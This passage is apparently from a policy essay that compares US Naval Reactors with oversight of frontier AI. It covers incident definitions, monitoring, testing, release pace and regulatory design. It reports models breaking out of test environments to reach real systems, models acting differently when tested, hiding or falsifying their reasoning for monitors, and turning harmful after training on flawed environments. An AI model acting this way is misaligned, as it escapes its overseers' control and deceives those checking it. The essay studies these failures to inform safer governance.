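The Navy's definition of a reactor accident is narrow, but it lets outsiders estimate the accident rate and notice if it rises. Frontier AI has no equivalent definition. A model might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system, or it might mislead the people checking it, and no common unit covers all of these. One study in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report.

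In the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said it and a testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Nobody was hurt, so a strict definition of failure modelled on the Navy's might leave these events out. Under a definition that included them, several failures would have occurred within months.

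The companies currently make this judgement themselves. Anthropic said the cases it reported in October had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those it had disclosed in the summer. It also briefed the White House and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved. Its assessment may well be right, but a body with a combined mandate would also be judging its own failures. Naval Reactors does that too, but a reactor meltdown would be much harder to hide than an AI failure.

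Some AI failures could go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its first cases only after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. This is encouraging in that a company learned from a competitor's mistake, much as crews in the naval programme learn from faults on other ships. But the failures had already happened, and nobody had recognised them. Reactor instruments can mislead people, as at Three Mile Island, but an overheating core eventually becomes obvious.

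Even a good count would prove less for AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer runs 100,000 tests of a model and sees no serious failure. By the reasoning behind the upper bound for naval reactors, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If the model performed ten million tasks, it could fail seriously about 300 times. This bound assumes the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

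### Limits that engineers can enforce

A crew can keep a reactor safe without knowing what is happening at every point in its fuel. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a core. Engineers can work out a region of safe operation and use a fairly simple separate system, such as the automatic scram, to keep the reactor inside it. Nobody has found a similarly short list of measurements for keeping a frontier model safe.

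Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in critical systems such as flight controls, divide safety engineering into eight steps. The first five describe the system's surroundings, its purpose, its hazards and the safety requirements that follow. These are difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. The next two specify how the system will work and check that the finished system meets the requirements. These are difficult because nobody fully understands how a learned model produces its behaviour. The last step makes the overall case that the system is safe.

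They compare AI with aviation, where no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its software met the requirements. The software-related crashes came from mistakes in the requirements, when people had not foreseen a hazard or had underestimated it. AI developers therefore face both the problem of checking that a system meets its requirements, which aviation has largely solved, and the problem of getting the requirements right, which still causes crashes.

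A reactor's safety also depends on its job and the ship it is in. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Likewise, a model safe as a writing assistant may be dangerous as an agent that controls other software. Naval Reactors knows every ship, crew and supplier that handles its reactors, whereas the public can use a frontier model for almost anything.

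Developers can surround a model with other safeguards. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a little like a scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor, but it is less dependable than control rods because the monitor is itself a learned system, and engineers can't predict its mistakes as confidently. Anthropic also admitted that before the incidents it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, whereas designers of a naval plant assume that any single part may fail.

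Somebody also has to act on the warnings. Dietterich describes fifteen trials of face recognition by the South Wales police, in which the system found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were false. He thought a careful organisation could handle this at a public event by checking each alarm, but an officer in a gunfight could not. He concluded that nobody should use AI where the people around it can't reach high reliability. Large numbers of fast AI agents could similarly produce more alarms than people have time to investigate properly.

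The best reply is that engineers can learn how models fail, as Rickover's engineers learned about corrosion and radiation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to do serious harm to complete its tasks, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that flawed environments are one cause of misbehavior and that better training would help. But Anthropic does not claim they are the only cause, and an experiment on one fault is far from a theory that predicts what a new model will do.

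### Testing a model before it goes to sea

Rickover built a full-size plant in Idaho so that failures that might happen at sea would show up on land. AI developers can do better in one respect, because they can test an exact copy of the model they release. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a reactor cannot do. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

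The summer's incidents show the opposite mistake. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, when in fact they could reach the internet. It first suspected that the models had explained away evidence that the systems they found were real. But when Anthropic later edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took harmful actions. The company noted that its models had kept to their assigned tasks, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Even so, a model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and the test itself can cause an accident.

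A prototype reactor can kill people too, as SL-1 did, but the Idaho desert kept the public at a distance. Distance doesn't protect the public from a software test if somebody leaves a connection open. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, checking models only before release would be too late, just as it would be too late to first inspect a naval reactor on the day the ship sailed.

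### Twenty-seven designs in 55 years

By 2003 Naval Reactors had produced 27 plant designs in 55 years, or about one every two years. In the autumn of 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). The comparison exaggerates the difference, because designing a reactor plant is a bigger undertaking than updating a model, and models released so close together may have much in common. But oversight at the Navy's pace would clearly not keep up. Naval Reactors headquarters evaluates a shipyard every two years, and at the autumn's rate Google DeepMind would release about 59 models in that time.

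The office's way of learning from faults also takes time. A fast-moving developer might replace a model before anyone had studied its faults, and the replacement might fail differently. Anthropic's checks became overloaded in the spring, when work arrived faster than reviewers could handle it.

AI's speed does make some faults easier to fix. The Navy needs a shipyard to replace a bad pipe, while a developer can withdraw a faulty model or change it for every user at once. Anthropic lost only three days when it restarted the training that had gone wrong. This speed helps most with faults that people notice quickly. It doesn't help with stolen copies or with openly released models that people have already downloaded.

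### What critics and defenders of nuclear analogies say

Much of the criticism of nuclear analogies is about weapons rather than reactors. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy, although she finds part of it helpful. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a few chief executives can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. She argues that the comparison rightly draws attention to the danger, in both cases, of giving one person so much responsibility.

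Her point also applies to Naval Reactors, where a single director settles disputes about safety. The office's supporters see this as a strength because everyone knows who is responsible. The two views are easier to reconcile if different people hold the power to stop and the power to go ahead. One cautious person can safely have the power to stop a reactor or a model, since stopping it by mistake usually just causes delay. If the same person can also start it over everyone else's objections, a mistake may lead to disaster. Stopping can also be dangerous when lives depend on the machine, as they did aboard the *Thresher*.

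*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI has uses across the whole economy, and that people can download and modify many advanced models. This matters for a combined mandate too, because the body would control only its own models, whereas Naval Reactors is responsible for every American naval reactor. Vermeer found that governments have had far more trouble governing things without a physical form, so an AI body could supervise the computers more easily than the models that run on them.

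Defenders of the comparison are usually thinking of civilian nuclear power. Robinson argued that AI companies should work like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. He said AI companies didn't know how to do this, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers.

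In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science, Bhardwaj describes the AI companies as hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel forced to follow, and a single accident could damage them all. He argues that the nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already exploring a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

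The nuclear utilities' institute is a better precedent for the present AI industry than Naval Reactors, since it involves several private companies. But the institute worked alongside the NRC, which could shut down a plant. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord will also need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* also calls for outside rules, so that the companies' decisions serve the public interest.

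Hatz defends a more modest use of nuclear history, arguing that comparisons can supply useful concepts and warnings even when the technologies differ, and that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The studies she reviews on domestic safety rules draw mainly on agencies such as the NRC and the aviation regulator. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate, which is close to the opposite of Naval Reactors. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating AI as so new that the lessons of older disasters no longer apply. Those lessons are mostly about hurry, poor communication and incentives, and an organisation can apply them before scientists fully understand how models behave.

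### The case for combining the roles

Some of the most important faults in a model are visible only during its training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for trouble. If a developer trains a model on how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models this way in some runs because of faulty settings in its own software. A tester who received the finished model a month before release could not have found those settings, and might have trusted reasoning that had become less reliable.

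People who help build a system can also correct the cause of a problem. A tester can tell the company that a model cheats, but a builder can find and remove the training environments that taught it to cheat. Naval Reactors has the same advantage when a ship reports repeated mistakes.

A separate regulator that lacks this knowledge may do harm as well as too little good, because its approval reassures the public and politicians, and the developer can point to it if something goes wrong. Studies in Hatz's review recommend deep technical expertise inside the regulator and monitoring throughout a model's life. The federal testing centre is far from having either. If the choice were between an ignorant regulator and a competent builder with a strong safety culture, relying on the builder might well be safer.

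Another option is for resident examiners to watch the training without owning the model, and for the government to hire enough engineers to understand what the examiners see. More funding can make a regulator better informed, but a builder has a stake in its own product however much is spent. Anthropic's insiders had full access to the training environments, and some of them still approved the ones that its monitors had flagged. Anthropic planned to have the testing organisation METR review the summer's incidents independently, which suggests that it also saw value in an outside opinion.

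### The least unsafe version

A combined mandate would be least dangerous if the body holding it met the conditions in the table. Naval Reactors meets all but the last.

| Condition | Naval Reactors | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government engineers who can match the builders' best | About 300 at headquarters in 2003 | About 30 staff of all kinds at the federal testing centre |
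| One accountable head who is hard to remove | Eight-year term, protected by law | An acting director at the testing centre |
| No need to sell and no race to win | One customer and no competitor | Several companies competing for customers and investors |
| A defined accident, and reports of smaller faults | Both, though the fault reports are private | Some state reporting duties, and no agreed definition |
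| Tests that predict behaviour in use | Land prototypes and well-understood physics | Models may behave differently in tests |
| Safe limits that a separate system can enforce | Automatic shutdown and trained crews | Monitors that are themselves learned, and public use |
| Time to finish checking before the next design | 27 designs in 55 years | Four models in seven weeks from one company |
| An outsider who can refuse | None on reactor safety | No licensing body |

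Congress could create some of these conditions with laws and funding. It could give an agency a director with secure tenure, several hundred well-paid engineers and the right to receive reports of every serious fault. It could also require a wait between a model's training and its use to give the agency more time, as Amodei has proposed for much stronger models. These steps would take years, and the naval example suggests that they should come before the agency has to approve models, since Rickover's group learned its subject before it had a reactor to approve.

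The lack of tests and safe limits is a harder problem, because developing them depends on research that nobody can schedule. Without them, even a director with Rickover's knowledge and authority would often be guessing. Naval reactors have large safety margins and tend to correct their own changes in power, which helps protect against a director's bad decisions. An AI director would have much less protection against mistakes.

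Frontier AI therefore needs one thing that Naval Reactors has managed without, a separate group that must approve the riskiest steps, such as training a much more capable model or letting it act on the open internet. The combined body could still design models, write the technical rules and watch the training every day. The separate group would need its own engineers, access to the combined body's records and members whose careers did not depend on that body's success. The Navy's flooding-safety programme already works in a similar way.
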